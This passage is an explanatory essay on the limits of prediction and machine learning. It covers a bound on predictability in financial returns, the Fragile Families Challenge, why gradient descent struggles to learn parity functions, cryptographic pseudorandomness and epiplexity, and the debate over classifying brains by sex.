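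Each label is y = f + ε, where f is the part that the true relationship predicts and ε is noise with variance σ². Now take any program whose prediction for a new case is a weighted sum of the T training labels:

prediction = K₁y₁ + K₂y₂ + … + K_T y_T

The coefficients K may depend on the inputs in any way, but not on the labels. A nearest-neighbour program has this form because it copies the label of the most similar training example, which means that example has a coefficient of 1 and all the others have 0.

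Since every training label contains noise, the prediction contains K₁ε₁ + K₂ε₂ + … + K_Tε_T. If the noise in different examples is independent, the expected square of this sum is σ²(K₁² + K₂² + … + K_T²). Chen and colleagues define the *limits-to-learning gap*, L, as the average of K₁² + K₂² + … + K_T² over the held-out cases. The noise that the program has copied from its training labels therefore adds σ²L to its error. The new case has noise of its own, which adds σ². The program may also get f wrong, which can only make things worse, so with large samples

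mean squared error ≥ σ²(1 + L)

Dividing both sides by the variance of the labels turns the left side into 1 − R²_OOS. On the right, σ² divided by that variance is 1 − R²\*. So

1 − R²_OOS ≥ (1 − R²\*)(1 + L)

which rearranges to

R²\* ≥ (R²_OOS + L) / (1 + L)

L depends on the inputs and the learning method but not on the labels, so a researcher can calculate it before deciding what to predict. The nearest-neighbour program has an L of 1. A program that averages the labels of the ten nearest examples has an L of 10 × (1/10)² = 0.1, because averaging cancels much of the noise. Linear regression with two weights and 684 months of training data has an L of about 2/684, or 0.003.

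Suppose a program has an L of 0.5 and a held-out score of −0.05, which is slightly worse than it would get by predicting the average every time. The bound is (−0.05 + 0.5)/(1 + 0.5) = 0.30, so someone who knew the true relationship could account for at least 30 per cent of the variance, even though most researchers would conclude from the score that there was nothing to find. If there had been nothing to find, f would be zero and the variance of the labels would be σ². The program's mean squared error would then be σ²(1 + L), its expected score would be −L = −0.5, and the bound would be (−0.5 + 0.5)/1.5 = 0. The program did far better than −0.5, so it must have picked up something real, though not enough to outweigh the noise it copied.

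Chen and colleagues applied the bound to monthly data on US financial markets, including stock returns, dividends, interest rates and inflation. They expanded these series into 20,000 inputs using random nonlinear formulas. They trained a linear model with a penalty on large weights on data from 1933 to 1989 and tested it on data from 1990 to 2024. Its held-out R² for stock market returns was negative. Yet they conclude that at least 20 per cent of the variation in returns is predictable, while the best existing models explain 1 or 2 per cent. After allowing for sampling error, this minimum is 19 per cent for one type of random formula and 9 per cent for another.

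They also tested the method on artificial targets whose true R² they had set, at values from 0 to about 0.75. The bound with the allowance for sampling error was below the true value every time. For some of the real series, other models later came close to the bound. For the Treasury bill rate, the bound was 10 per cent and their best model matched it. For the ratio of dividends to earnings, the bound was 67 per cent and their best model reached 42 per cent. But for the yield on long-term government bonds, the bound was 27 per cent and none of their models exceeded 1 per cent.

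The theorem makes no assumption about the shape of the true relationship, but it makes strong assumptions about the noise, which must be independent from month to month, have constant variance and be unrelated to the inputs. Real markets go through calm and turbulent periods, so Chen and colleagues rescaled each series by its mean and standard deviation over the previous 36 months, cut off values more than three standard deviations from the mean, and removed whatever could be predicted from the previous month's value. In simulations with changing volatility, the bound held with and without the rescaling and cutting.

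Bryzgalova (2026), in her discussion of *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, objects that the bound applies to these transformed series rather than to the original ones. For example, the ratio of dividends to share prices has a month-to-month correlation of 0.98. Removing what the previous month predicts leaves 1 − 0.98², or about 4 per cent, of its variance. A bound of 33 per cent on the remainder is therefore only about 1.3 per cent of the original variance.

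This objection hardly affects the claim about stock returns, since one month's return barely helps predict the next. For returns, Bryzgalova's concern is the trimming of extreme values. The trimming changed the returns for 25 months, including the crashes of October 1987 and October 2008, and earlier research found that returns are most predictable in recessions. A bound for the trimmed returns may therefore be a poor guide to the actual ones.

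She also points out that the bound is sensitive to small changes. In a program with nearly thirty times as many inputs as months, L and the held-out R² are both large and almost cancel. With an L of 2.0, the bound is 10 per cent if the held-out R² is −1.70, but 6.7 per cent if it is −1.80. Another problem is that the published table gives the highest bound across many program sizes. Each bound separately has at most about a 5 per cent chance of exceeding the truth, but the highest has a greater chance.

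The paper discloses that Kelly works for AQR Capital Management, an investment firm, and that Malamud is a consultant to it. Both had previously argued for complex forecasting models, and the firm may use similar techniques. These ties don't affect whether the derivation is valid, which anyone can check. The figure of 20 per cent is harder to verify because it depends on many choices about data and settings, and no model has come near it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that sampling variation may put a hard limit on how much of the pattern anyone can extract.

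### The Fragile Families Challenge

A single team's failure to predict something might only show that the team was bad at machine learning. In the lecture slides *Prediction about people is hard*, Garg gives this as one reason for a common challenge, in which many teams attempt the same predictions from the same data. Another reason is that failed attempts often go unpublished. The best-known example in social science is the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results Salganik and colleagues published in 2020.

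The data came from a study of about 5,000 families with a child born around 2000 in large American cities. By the time the child was nine, researchers had surveyed the families five times and recorded 12,942 variables, including income, the parents' relationship, teachers' reports and tests of the child's thinking. The Challenge was to predict six outcomes at age 15. Three were measured on a scale (the child's school grades, the child's "grit", or perseverance, and the family's material hardship), and three were yes-or-no (eviction, a layoff and job training). According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, 160 teams submitted predictions, some built on social theory and others on as many variables as possible.

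The organisers released the outcomes for some families and scored the predictions on others. For grades, the teams had 2,121 training cases, and the best held-out R² was 0.19. Accuracy was also low for the other five outcomes. Even with thousands of extra variables and the latest methods, the best predictions were only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark model.

How disappointing the scores are depends on what one expected. In their course notes, *Limits to prediction*, Narayanan and Salganik (2020) recall that the scores surprised Salganik, a sociologist. Narayanan, a computer scientist, had not known what scores to expect, and wondered whether any improvement on earlier models should count as a success. The scores are also hard to compare with each other, because an R² means something different for a rare event. In the training data, only 6 per cent of cases involved an eviction,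 while 21 per cent involved a layoff and 23 per cent involved job training.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, a team that included Salganik, divide a program's expected squared error into two parts:

expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

The irreducible error is the average variance in grades among children with the same values on all 12,942 variables, and it is the lowest error any program can reach using those variables. The learning error is the average squared difference between the program's prediction for a group of children with the same values and that group's true mean grade. A better program or a larger sample can reduce the learning error.

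The best model for grades left 81 per cent of the variance unexplained, and how much of that was learning error cannot be determined from its score. The limits-to-learning bound might help if its assumptions held. If a program of the right form had an R² of 0.19 and an L of 0.2, the true R² would be at least 0.39/1.2 = 0.325, so at least 13.5 of the 81 percentage points would be learning error.

Lundberg and colleagues looked for the causes by interviewing 40 of the families. They deliberately included many children whose grades the best model had badly overestimated or underestimated, and none from its training set. The main interviewers did not know the predicted or actual grades. The model had predicted grades of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4 for a boy they call Charles, but he reported 1.75. He attended school online, and that term he worked in the basement, where he often played video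 games instead. His mother put a stop to it and his grades recovered. A girl they call Bella had a happy childhood, but after the last survey the model could use, her father died and her mother became depressed. Bella later dropped out of school.

A program could not have predicted these events from data that ended at age nine, however many families the data covered. Other causes were already present by then, but the surveys had not recorded them. Lola did better than predicted, with 3.75 instead of 3.04. While her mother was involved in illegal activities, an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school each morning, and her grandparents had given her an address that let her attend a better school. Hennessey did worse than predicted, reporting 1.25 instead of 2.71. She had said in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four options. In the interview she described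 fights, and times when her mother threw her out of the house.

Questions about neighbours and grandparents might have reduced the irreducible error, but the program would then have had more variables to learn about from the same 2,121 children. Even if each of the 12,942 variables had only two values, there would be 2^12,942 possible combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Narayanan and Salganik call this shortage of cases "the 8 billion problem", because the world's population limits how many people a program can learn from. The program has to treat children with different answers as alike in some respects, and those may be the wrong ones.

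The interviews cannot show how much of the error came from each source. It is also easy to find a reason for a child's grades in hindsight, and Lundberg and colleagues say only that such events may have caused the surprising results. Their most useful finding may be that they did not come across any small set of additional questions that they thought would have greatly improved the predictions.

### What a failed prediction can prove

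One successful program is enough to show that labels are predictable from inputs, but a failed program shows much less, because a different one might have succeeded. To show that the labels are not predictable, a researcher would have to rule out every possible program. Downey and Slavitt write in *How Classifiable Is It? (Part 2)* that the best model so far gives a lower bound on how well categories can be told apart, but reveals little about the upper bound.

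Mathematical proofs can rule out whole classes of programs, but only under their assumptions. Suppose a label is 1 when exactly one of two yes-or-no inputs is 1. No program that computes z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and answers 1 only when z is positive can get all four cases right. The input (0, 0) requires b to be negative or zero, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) require w₁ + b and w₂ + b to be positive. Then w₁ + w₂ + b must also be positive, so the program gets (1, 1) wrong. If we add the product x₁x₂ as a third input, the proof no longer applies, and the formula z = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ − 0.5 gets every case right.

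Experiments have a similar weakness, since they cover only the programs and settings that someone tried. A challenge with 160 teams is better evidence, because so many teams are unlikely to have all made the same mistake. But all the teams used the same data. If many survey answers are missing, or if one term's self-reported grades are a poor measure of how a child is doing at school, every team will score worse.

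Yan and Rahal (2025) argue in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* that the word "irreducible" is misleading for this reason. They separate true randomness from errors that more knowledge could remove, including poorly measured labels, missing or poorly measured inputs, and a program that has not captured the true relationship. They call only the randomness irreducible, and nobody can measure it until all the other errors are gone. The error that Lundberg and colleagues call irreducible is fixed only for a given set of inputs. Data that end at age nine cannot include the death of Bella's father, but a survey at fourteen could have recorded it.

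New kinds of data can help models find patterns they would otherwise miss. *Large language models predict cognition and education* used language models to analyse essays written by people born in Britain in 1958. Its predictions of their cognitive ability and educational attainment were close to, or better than, those based on genetic data or expert assessments. According to the paper, these results may not carry over to today's pupils.

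A drawback of Yan and Rahal's position is that if people can blame any failure on data that nobody has collected yet, no failure can count against the claim that life outcomes are predictable in principle. Yan and Rahal do not make that claim themselves, and recommend only tentative statements about how predictable things are with current data and technology. Such statements can be testable, and they can also be useful, since a school that has to decide at age nine which children will need help cannot use a survey from age fourteen.

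When many examples have the same inputs, as with grains that share a yellowness score, researchers can show that there is a limit to how well those inputs predict the labels by counting how often the labels differ. They can't use this method with 12,942 variables per child, because hardly any two children will match. Adding inputs may make the labels more predictable, but it also makes any remaining limit harder to prove.

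In such cases, researchers can at least check whether their procedure would have found a pattern if one existed. They can keep the real inputs, replace the labels with artificial ones that depend on those inputs to a known degree, and rerun the procedure. Chen and colleagues did this in simulations, and the program's held-out R² was often negative even though the artificial targets were substantially predictable. A negative score from that program on real labels is therefore no evidence that a pattern is absent. If a procedure does recover the artificial patterns, its failure on the real labels is evidence against patterns of similar form and strength, but not against patterns that gradient descent cannot learn from any number of examples.

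## Real patterns that training cannot reach

A learner trained by gradient descent can do no better than guessing even when its labels are accurate, its model class contains the right rule, and it has unlimited examples. In the best-studied case, the rule is simple and another method finds it almost at once, but gradient descent misses it because of how it searches.

### A lamp with hidden wiring

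Suppose a panel has 50 switches and one lamp. Some of the switches are wired so that flipping any one of them toggles the lamp, much as two switches can control one landing light. The other switches do nothing. The lamp is off when every switch is down, so it is on whenever an odd number of the wired switches are up. A learner sees the panel in many random settings, each labelled "on" or "off", and has to predict the lamp for new settings without touching the switches itself.

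The label is the *parity* of the wired switches, meaning whether an odd or an even number of them are up. With two wired switches, parity is the function that logicians call exclusive or, or XOR:

| Switch A | Switch B | Lamp |
|---|---|---|
| down | down | off |
| down | up | on |
| up | down | on |
| up | up | off |

When A is up, the lamp is on in one row and off in the other, and the same is true when A is down. So A alone doesn't help predict the lamp, and neither does B alone. Three switches wired this way have eight settings, four of which light the lamp. Someone who knows only the positions of A and B still can't predict the lamp, because one position of C lights it and the other doesn't. However many switches there are, if the position of even one is unknown, the lamp is as likely to be on as off.

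For most patterns, a learner predicts better once it has found part of the pattern. The assayer's program, for example, identified a good deal of gold by its yellowness before anyone measured density. But with parity, a learner that has found 24 of 25 wired switches predicts no better than one that has found none.

### Solving for the wiring

Algebra handles this problem easily. Let s₁ be 1 if switch 1 is wired and 0 if it isn't, and so on for the others. Every example then gives an equation, in which addition keeps only whether the total is odd or even (so 1 + 1 = 0). Take a panel of three switches and three examples:

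- Switches 1 and 2 are up and the lamp is on: s₁ + s₂ = 1
- Switches 2 and 3 are up and the lamp is on: s₂ + s₃ = 1
- All three are up and the lamp is off: s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0

Adding the first equation to the last cancels s₁ and s₂ and leaves s₃ = 1. The second equation then gives s₂ = 0, and the first gives s₁ = 1, so the electrician wired switches 1 and 3.

Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving linear equations, does the same for 50 switches. It needs 50 equations, none of which follows from the others. Random settings sometimes produce redundant equations, but with 60 settings the chance that the wiring is still undetermined is below one in a thousand.

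The method is fragile because one wrong label can spoil every equation it is added to. If 5 per cent of the labels are wrong, a batch of 50 has about a 1 in 13 chance of containing no errors, so one could try many batches. But for a panel of 1,000 switches, the chance of a clean batch is about 5 × 10⁻²³. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) reports a general belief that even slight noise makes the problem inherently slow. With k wired switches among n, the number of computing steps would have to grow roughly as n to a power proportional to k.

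### Why the gradient is almost the same for every wiring

A neural network with one hidden layer of 75 units can represent any parity of 50 inputs. But gradient descent has to find the right weights by following slopes, and the slopes depend very little on which switches are wired.

To see why, we can write −1 for a switch that is up or a lamp that is on, and +1 for a switch that is down or a lamp that is off. The label y is then the product of the wired inputs. If we multiply the labels of two different candidate wirings, every switch they share cancels, because (−1)² and (+1)² are both 1. This leaves the product of the switches that belong to only one of the wirings, which averages zero over all settings of the panel. The two wirings' labels are therefore uncorrelated, even if the wirings differ by a single switch.

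Now take any weight in the network. Let p be the network's output and g the rate at which p would change if that weight changed slightly. For the squared loss ½(p − y)², the slope averaged over all settings is

E[(p − y)g] = E[pg] − E[yg]

E[pg] does not involve the label, so it is the same for every wiring. Only E[yg], the correlation between the label and g, depends on the wiring.

But a single function g of the switches cannot correlate strongly with many uncorrelated functions at once. The squares of its correlations with the candidate wirings add up to at most E[g²], just as the squares of a vector's coordinates add up to its squared length. If E[g²] is 1 and there are M candidates, the average squared correlation is at most 1/M.

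With 3 wired switches among 50, there are 19,600 candidates, so a typical correlation is no larger than 1/√19,600, or about 0.007. With 25 wired switches, there are about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ candidates, and the limit falls to about 0.00000009. Detecting a correlation c above the noise of random sampling takes roughly 1/c² examples, or about 20,000 with 3 wired switches and 130 trillion with 25. Gaussian elimination needs 60 examples in either case.

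Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, proved a general version of this argument. If H is the set of candidate functions and they are all uncorrelated, then

variance of the gradient across H ≤ G² / |H|

where G² limits how sensitive the network's output is to its weights. The network still moves during training, but in nearly the same direction whichever candidate is true. The bound holds for every architecture, so adding layers or units does not remove the problem. In their experiment, they trained a network with one hidden layer on the parity of a random subset of its inputs. At around 30 inputs, its accuracy had not risen above chance after a reasonable training time.

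Parity is hard to learn when the subset of inputs that determines the label is unknown. If the label is always the parity of all the inputs, a designer can choose a network that learns it.

*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) identifies nearly flat regions of the loss as an obstacle to training tree tensor networks, which combine their inputs by multiplication along the branches of a tree. These models can represent parity, and those with the smallest weights that produce their output have no local minima above the lowest loss. But near a half-learned parity of n inputs, moving the weights a small distance lowers the loss at most in proportion to that distance raised to the power n/2. With 50 inputs, moving by 0.1 would lower the loss by roughly 0.1²⁵, or 10⁻²⁵. Tree tensor networks are simpler than ordinary neural networks,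 so the result only suggests where the difficulty may lie in ordinary networks.

### Counting the questions a learner must ask

In the 1990s Michael Kearns turned this kind of argument into a general limit. In his *statistical-query* model, the learner specifies a quantity computable from a single example, such as "1 if switch 4 is up and the lamp is on, otherwise 0". It receives only that quantity's average over the population, with an error of up to a tolerance τ, and never the examples themselves. Gradient descent looks like a case of this, since each slope is an average over examples, with a small error from sampling.

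Suppose every quantity lies between −1 and 1 and τ is 0.1. For each question there is a neutral answer, the average that would result if a coin toss decided the lamp. By the same sum of squares, the true average can differ from the neutral answer by more than 0.1 for at most 1/0.1² = 100 candidate wirings. For all the others, the neutral answer is within the tolerance. If the learner keeps getting neutral answers, each question rules out at most 100 candidates, so to be certain of identifying one among M it needs

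number of questions ≥ τ²(M − 1)

The number of questions is 196 for 3 wired switches among 50, about 1.3 trillion for 25 among 50, and about 10²⁷ for 50 among 100. Each training step gives a network with a million weights a million answers, so the second case would take about 1.3 million steps and the third about 10²¹.

The bound does not apply to Gaussian elimination because it uses the exact label of each example. But ordinary training also uses individual examples, usually in small batches, so *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) objects to reading the 2017 result as a proof that such training must fail. The gradient on a single example depends on that example's label, so the right algorithm can reconstruct the parity from a list of such gradients.

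*Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) collects cases in which the statistical-query bounds mispredict stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual form of training, which computes each step from one or a few random examples. One case is equivalent to a panel of switches where only one controls the lamp. With 1,000 switches, 20 examples are nearly always enough to identify it, since the chance that some other switch has agreed with the lamp all 20 times is about one in a thousand. The number of steps that SGD needs on a simple two-layer network grows only with the logarithm of the number of switches, but a version of the statistical-query bound predicts that it will grow as a power of that number.

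The bound fails here because it allows any error within the tolerance, including the most harmful one. Suppose the learner queries the correlation of every switch with the lamp, scaled so that the list of 1,000 numbers has length 1. The wired switch's value is then about 0.03. An error of that size concentrated on the wired switch could erase it, and ruling out such an error in general takes on the order of 1,000 examples. Real sampling error is spread over all the switches, so the wired one still stands out.

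The prediction that SGD must fail on parity does not hold for every possible network. As Barzilai and Shamir recount, Emmanuel Abbe, Colin Sandon and others built a contrived network on which SGD learns parities. They arranged its units so that training simulates a general-purpose computer, which can then run Gaussian elimination.

Barzilai and Shamir also prove a limit for ordinary SGD without the statistical-query assumptions. Their target is sin(u·x), where x is a vector of d bell-curve inputs and u is an unknown weight vector of length √d. Like parity, it keeps alternating as a weighted sum of the inputs rises. They show that with two-layer networks, small steps and large enough d, the loss barely changes for at least e^(d^(1/3)) steps, a number that eventually outgrows every fixed power of d. Each example pushes the network's weights in a direction that is almost all noise, so they wander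 at random and hardly turn towards u. The proof needs the gradients to be reasonably well behaved. Those in the artificial network are not, so that network does not contradict the result. For standard networks, theory and experiments now agree fairly well that this kind of pattern is out of reach when there are many inputs.

### Small subsets and long training

Long training can be enough for a network to learn a parity that depends on only a few bits. Barak and colleagues trained 15 network configurations on parities of two, three or four bits out of 10, 20 or 30, with new examples at each step. Given a suitable step size, every configuration solved every size of problem within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of its runs. Networks also learned parities of three bits out of 50. In a typical run, accuracy did not improve for a long time, then rose quickly to 100%.

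Barak and colleagues saw no early successes in a million runs. A random search would sometimes succeed early, so the improvement does not seem to be blind luck. They trace it to a slight difference in the gradient that is there from the start. For a unit that adds up all 50 inputs, the slope for its weight on switch i depends on the average of y × xᵢ × (the unit's sensitivity). If switch i is one of the three wired switches, multiplying y by xᵢ cancels that switch and leaves a product of two inputs. Otherwise, the result is a product of four. Sums correlate better with products of fewer inputs. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) estimates the two correlations at around 1/50 and 1/2,500, leaving aside constant factors. The weights on the wired switches therefore get a slightly different push at each step, and the differences add up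 over thousands of steps.

Barak and colleagues prove that an idealised network spends almost all of its training time with an error of at least 49 per cent. A researcher who checks held-out accuracy halfway through training therefore cannot tell whether the network is about to succeed, needs a thousand times longer, or was given random labels.

The number of steps grew roughly as n to a power proportional to k, and faster than that on larger panels, so training longer is not a practical solution when 25 of 50 switches are wired.

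Adding units can reduce the number of training examples a network needs. Singh and colleagues studied an idealised learner that receives noisy gradients, and measured its *effective width*, roughly the number of substantially different functions that its units compute. To learn a parity of k bits among D, the effective width multiplied by the number of examples must reach about D^(k−1), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. That is 2,500 for 3 bits among 50 and 6.25 million for 5 bits. Once training has identified the relevant bits, a handful of units can compute the parity. Some of a neural network's excess size may therefore help it find a rule and be unnecessary afterwards.

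### Giving the learner part of the answer

Other remedies give the learner information that is hard to find from the labels. The simplest is to add an input. If the panel's designer supplies the product of two wired switches as a fifty-first input, only two inputs matter instead of three, and the number of candidates falls from 19,600 to 1,275. If she supplies the product of all three, a program with one weight can predict the lamp. But she has to know which product to supply, or supply them all. That is feasible when three switches are wired and there are 19,600 possible products, but not when 25 are wired and there are 1.3 × 10¹⁴.

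Labels for the intermediate steps also help. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues drew small images, each containing a line that sloped up or down, and grouped them into sets of k. The label of a set was the parity of its slopes. One network learned from this label alone, and another also learned from the slope of each line. The network with the extra labels did better after 2,500 training steps than the other did after 20,000, and for larger sets the other network made no progress. Both had the same architecture, so the difference came from the training signal.

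Long multiplication raises a similar problem. In 47 × 36, the units column gives 7 × 6 = 42, so we write 2 and carry 4. The tens column gives 4 × 6 + 7 × 3 + 4 = 49, so we write 9 and carry 4. The hundreds column gives 4 × 3 + 4 = 16, and the answer is 1,692. A network trained only on questions and answers is given the digits 2, 9, 6 and 1 but not the running sums 42, 49 and 16. Each digit keeps only the remainder of its sum after division by ten, as parity keeps only the remainder after division by two.

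*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) examined this failure in transformers, the network design behind current language models. A two-layer transformer multiplied four-digit numbers with 99 per cent accuracy when it also had to predict the running sum at each digit. The paper attributes the original failure to long-range dependency, since a middle digit of the product depends on many pairs of digits spread across both numbers.

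*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes that diagnosis. Each step of the method taught in primary school involves only two digits and a carry, so the paper attributes the long-range dependency to how the computation is laid out, not to multiplication itself. It also points out that standard transformers almost never succeed on numbers longer than those they trained on, a failure that 99 per cent accuracy on four-digit numbers does not rule out. The disagreement matters less for what a learner can find by itself, because running sums and a better layout both come from someone who already knows how to multiply.

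A curriculum can supply the steps gradually. In *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights, a string of 16 bits and asked for 16 pairs of bits in reply. The model could choose the first bit of each pair freely. The second bit had to be the parity of the first bit, the matching input bit and the second bit of the previous pair. All 16 pairs are correct in about one of every 65,536 random replies.

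The model first imitated 1,024 worked solutions, which was too few to learn the parities. It then went through reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's own attempts and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The average score stayed at 0.1, the reward for a reply with the right number of bits. Amani and colleagues then revealed most of each solution, so the model had to produce only the end. When only the last pair was missing, a guess was right half the time. As the model succeeded, they revealed less, and it learned the whole task in under 700 rounds.

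The curriculum shortens the task and also lets the model try both values of its free bit while everything before it stays fixed, so the model can detect that the correct parity bit changes too. At the panel, this is like flipping one switch and watching the lamp, which immediately identifies a wired switch. A learner that receives only random settings cannot do this. The method still needs worked solutions to reveal, and on ordinary mathematics problems it did not help models whose earlier training had already covered most of the problem types.

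### Patterns that no efficient learner can find

A particular way of learning fails on parity without noise, but Gaussian elimination solves it. Cryptographers rely on patterns that they believe no efficient method can learn. Noisy parity is one of them, and several encryption schemes depend on its difficulty.

A *pseudorandom generator* stretches a short random key into a much longer string of bits. No efficient program can distinguish that string from coin tosses, or predict its next bit, with more than a negligible advantage over chance. A program is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key's length. No one has proved that such generators exist, but they do if some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, which modern cryptography assumes.

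*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from machine learning. JAX, a programming library, produces random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on with a secret key. Suppose a learner receives these counting numbers as inputs and the first bit of each encrypted result as the label. Every label follows exactly from its input, and a short program plus the key reproduces them all, so the pattern is real both on Dennett's definition and in the population. But a learner that did appreciably better than chance on new inputs would have found a weakness in the cipher. If the cipher is sound, the learner's accuracy on new inputs will be about 50 per cent, however many examples it gets, up to the number an efficient program could process. A permutation test would not detect the dependence either.

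Whether data contain a pattern and whether a given observer can use it are thus separate questions. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure for the second. Among all programs that run within a time limit T and assign probabilities to the data X, take the program P that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to write out the data using the program. For the best program P\*, the first term is the *epiplexity* of the data (short for "epistemic complexity") and the second is their *time-bounded entropy*. Epiplexity measures the structure that an observer with time T can use, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to that observer. For labelled data, the program predicts the labels from the inputs.

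The table applies the two terms to strings of a million bits, with rounded values.

| Source of the string | Program | Random part, efficient observer | Random part, observer with unlimited time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | short | 1,000,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits |
| 0 and 1 in strict alternation | short | almost none | almost none |
| Pseudorandom generator with a random 256-bit key | short | almost 1,000,000 bits | 256 bits |

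With unlimited time, an observer could run the generator on every possible key and find the one that produces the string. An efficient observer can do no better than treat the string as coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for such an observer, the string's epiplexity and predictability are both close to zero.

An observer with limited time can also have reason to learn more structure than one with unlimited time. In Conway's Game of Life, a simple rule determines which squares on a grid are filled at each step. An observer with unlimited time needs only this rule. An observer without enough time to apply it can still predict a good deal by learning which shapes recur, how they move and what happens when they meet, but this takes a longer program than the rule itself.

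The definition of epiplexity limits how long the finished program may run, but not how long it may take to find. Naming the lamp's 25 wired switches among 50 takes only about 47 bits, and the resulting program predicts the lamp instantly. The definition therefore counts the wiring as usable structure, even though gradient descent on a standard network would not find it. The simplest practical estimate of epiplexity misses the wiring, because it uses the area under a network's loss curve above its final loss, and that area is zero for a network that never improves on chance. Finzi and colleagues mention that the definition could be restricted to models that a particular training procedure can reach. The lamp would then count as random for the network, even though someone who wrote down 60 equations could find its simple structure.

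## What classification accuracy shows about a category

A program that predicts labels well on properly held-out examples has found a real pattern. Researchers often want its accuracy to also prove that the labels reflect a genuine division in nature. Neuroscientists have argued since 2015 about whether accuracy can prove this for male and female brains.

### The brain mosaic and its critics

Everyone in the dispute accepts that the brains of men and women differ on average. In 2015 Daphna Joel, a neuroscientist at Tel Aviv University, and her colleagues asked whether these differences divide brains into two types. According to Fine and Sanchis Segura, the team used scans of more than 1,400 people and identified the ten regions that differed most in size between men and women. They classed each of these regions in every brain as male-typical, female-typical or intermediate.

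Joel restated the reasoning in a reply to critics, *Response to “Mosaic Brains?”* (Joel, 2015). She argued that brains would come in two distinct types only if individual features overlapped little between the sexes and each brain were internally consistent, with only male-typical or only female-typical features. Her team found that neither condition held. Brains with some features at the male end of the range and others at the female end, which the team called mosaics, were much more common than consistent ones, regardless of the sample, age group, type of scan or cutoff.

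Three letters to the same journal answered with classifiers. Marco Del Giudice and colleagues had predicted sex from Joel's own scans with 68.5 to 77.2 per cent accuracy, according to Lockhart (2023), in *Because the machine can discriminate*. Rosenblatt (2016), in *Multivariate revisit to “sex beyond the genitalia”*, reached about 80 per cent and concluded that brains are "typically male or typically female". Chekroud, Ward and colleagues (2016), in *Patterns in the human brain mosaic discriminate males from females*, reached 93 per cent on 400 people held out of training. (Lockhart gives 95 per cent for this letter, but the letter itself has 93.)

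Chekroud and colleagues drew the mildest conclusion, that the two sets of results were compatible. They agreed that no strict dichotomy exists, and pointed out that no single physical feature reliably distinguishes cats from dogs either.

A simple calculation supports Joel's critics. Suppose that each of ten brain regions has its male-typical form in 80 per cent of men and its female-typical form in the other 20 per cent, with the proportions reversed in women, and that the regions vary independently. Only about 11 per cent of men (0.8¹⁰) have the male-typical form in all ten regions. But a program that classifies each brain by the majority of its regions, and guesses when there is a tie, identifies the sex of 98 per cent of people. Most of these brains are therefore mosaics by Joel's standard, even though their sex is easy to identify.

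Del Giudice's group also tried Joel's method on the faces of different monkey species, which nobody doubts are distinct. Only 1.1 to 5.1 per cent of the monkeys had internally consistent faces, and the group argued that a method that finds so little consistency between species could hardly find it between the sexes. Joel replied that the important comparison is between consistent and mixed profiles. None of the monkeys had a substantially mixed profile, so by her criterion the method had correctly detected two populations. In human brains, mixed profiles far outnumber consistent ones.

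That answers the monkey example but not the simulations that Del Giudice's group ran alongside it. In those simulations, mixed profiles outnumbered consistent ones unless the sex differences, or the correlations between features, were extremely large. Joel took this as further evidence that distinct types are unlikely. It could equally mean that her method detects distinct types only in the most extreme cases. In the ten-region example it would find a mosaic, even though someone who knew a person's sex could predict the form of each region with 80 per cent accuracy. In a later comment, *Binary thinking about the sex binary*, Del Giudice treated internal consistency as a matter of degree and complained that Joel had misreported his simulations.

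### How much of the signal is head size

Men have larger heads than women on average, so a program could use head size alone to classify brains by sex. Chekroud and colleagues checked for this using a logistic regression on the thickness of the cortex and the volumes of structures beneath it in 1,566 people aged 19 to 35. When they left out the measurements related to head size, accuracy fell only from 93 to 92 per cent. When they used regression to subtract from every measurement the part that head size predicts, accuracy fell to 70 per cent.

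The two checks differ because everything in a large head tends to be large, so a program can still work out head size when the direct measurements are left out. The 70 per cent is also only about 12 points above what a program would score by always answering "female", since 57.7 per cent of the sample were women. Roughly two thirds of the classifier's advantage over that rule had come from size.

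*Univariate and multivariate sex differences and similarities in gray matter volume* makes a similar comparison for 18 brain regions involved in language. It reports that, given a randomly chosen man and woman, its model can tell which is which 89 per cent of the time from raw volumes and 68 per cent of the time after adjustment for head size. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

The pattern that distinguishes men's brains from women's includes something besides size, though. *Classifying sex with volume-matched brain MRI* compared men and women whose skulls had the same internal volume, and its program still reached 92 per cent accuracy on the cohort used for training and 85 per cent on another cohort. Matching favours women with large heads and men with small ones, who may be unusual in other ways, but the result on a second cohort is still hard to dismiss.

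### Many small differences and a single hump

A classifier can be accurate even when no single difference between the categories is large. *Sex differences in gray matter volume* compared 116 brain regions after adjusting for head size. It found no consistent sex difference in 83 of them and a consistent one in 19. The differences in those 19 regions, averaged over several adjustment methods, ranged from 0.22 to 0.38 standard deviations.

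In an arithmetic example that uses no brain data, two equally large groups differ by 0.2 in their average on each of 100 independent measurements. Within each group, every measurement follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Someone who used only one measurement, with a cutoff halfway between the two averages, would identify the correct group 54 per cent of the time.

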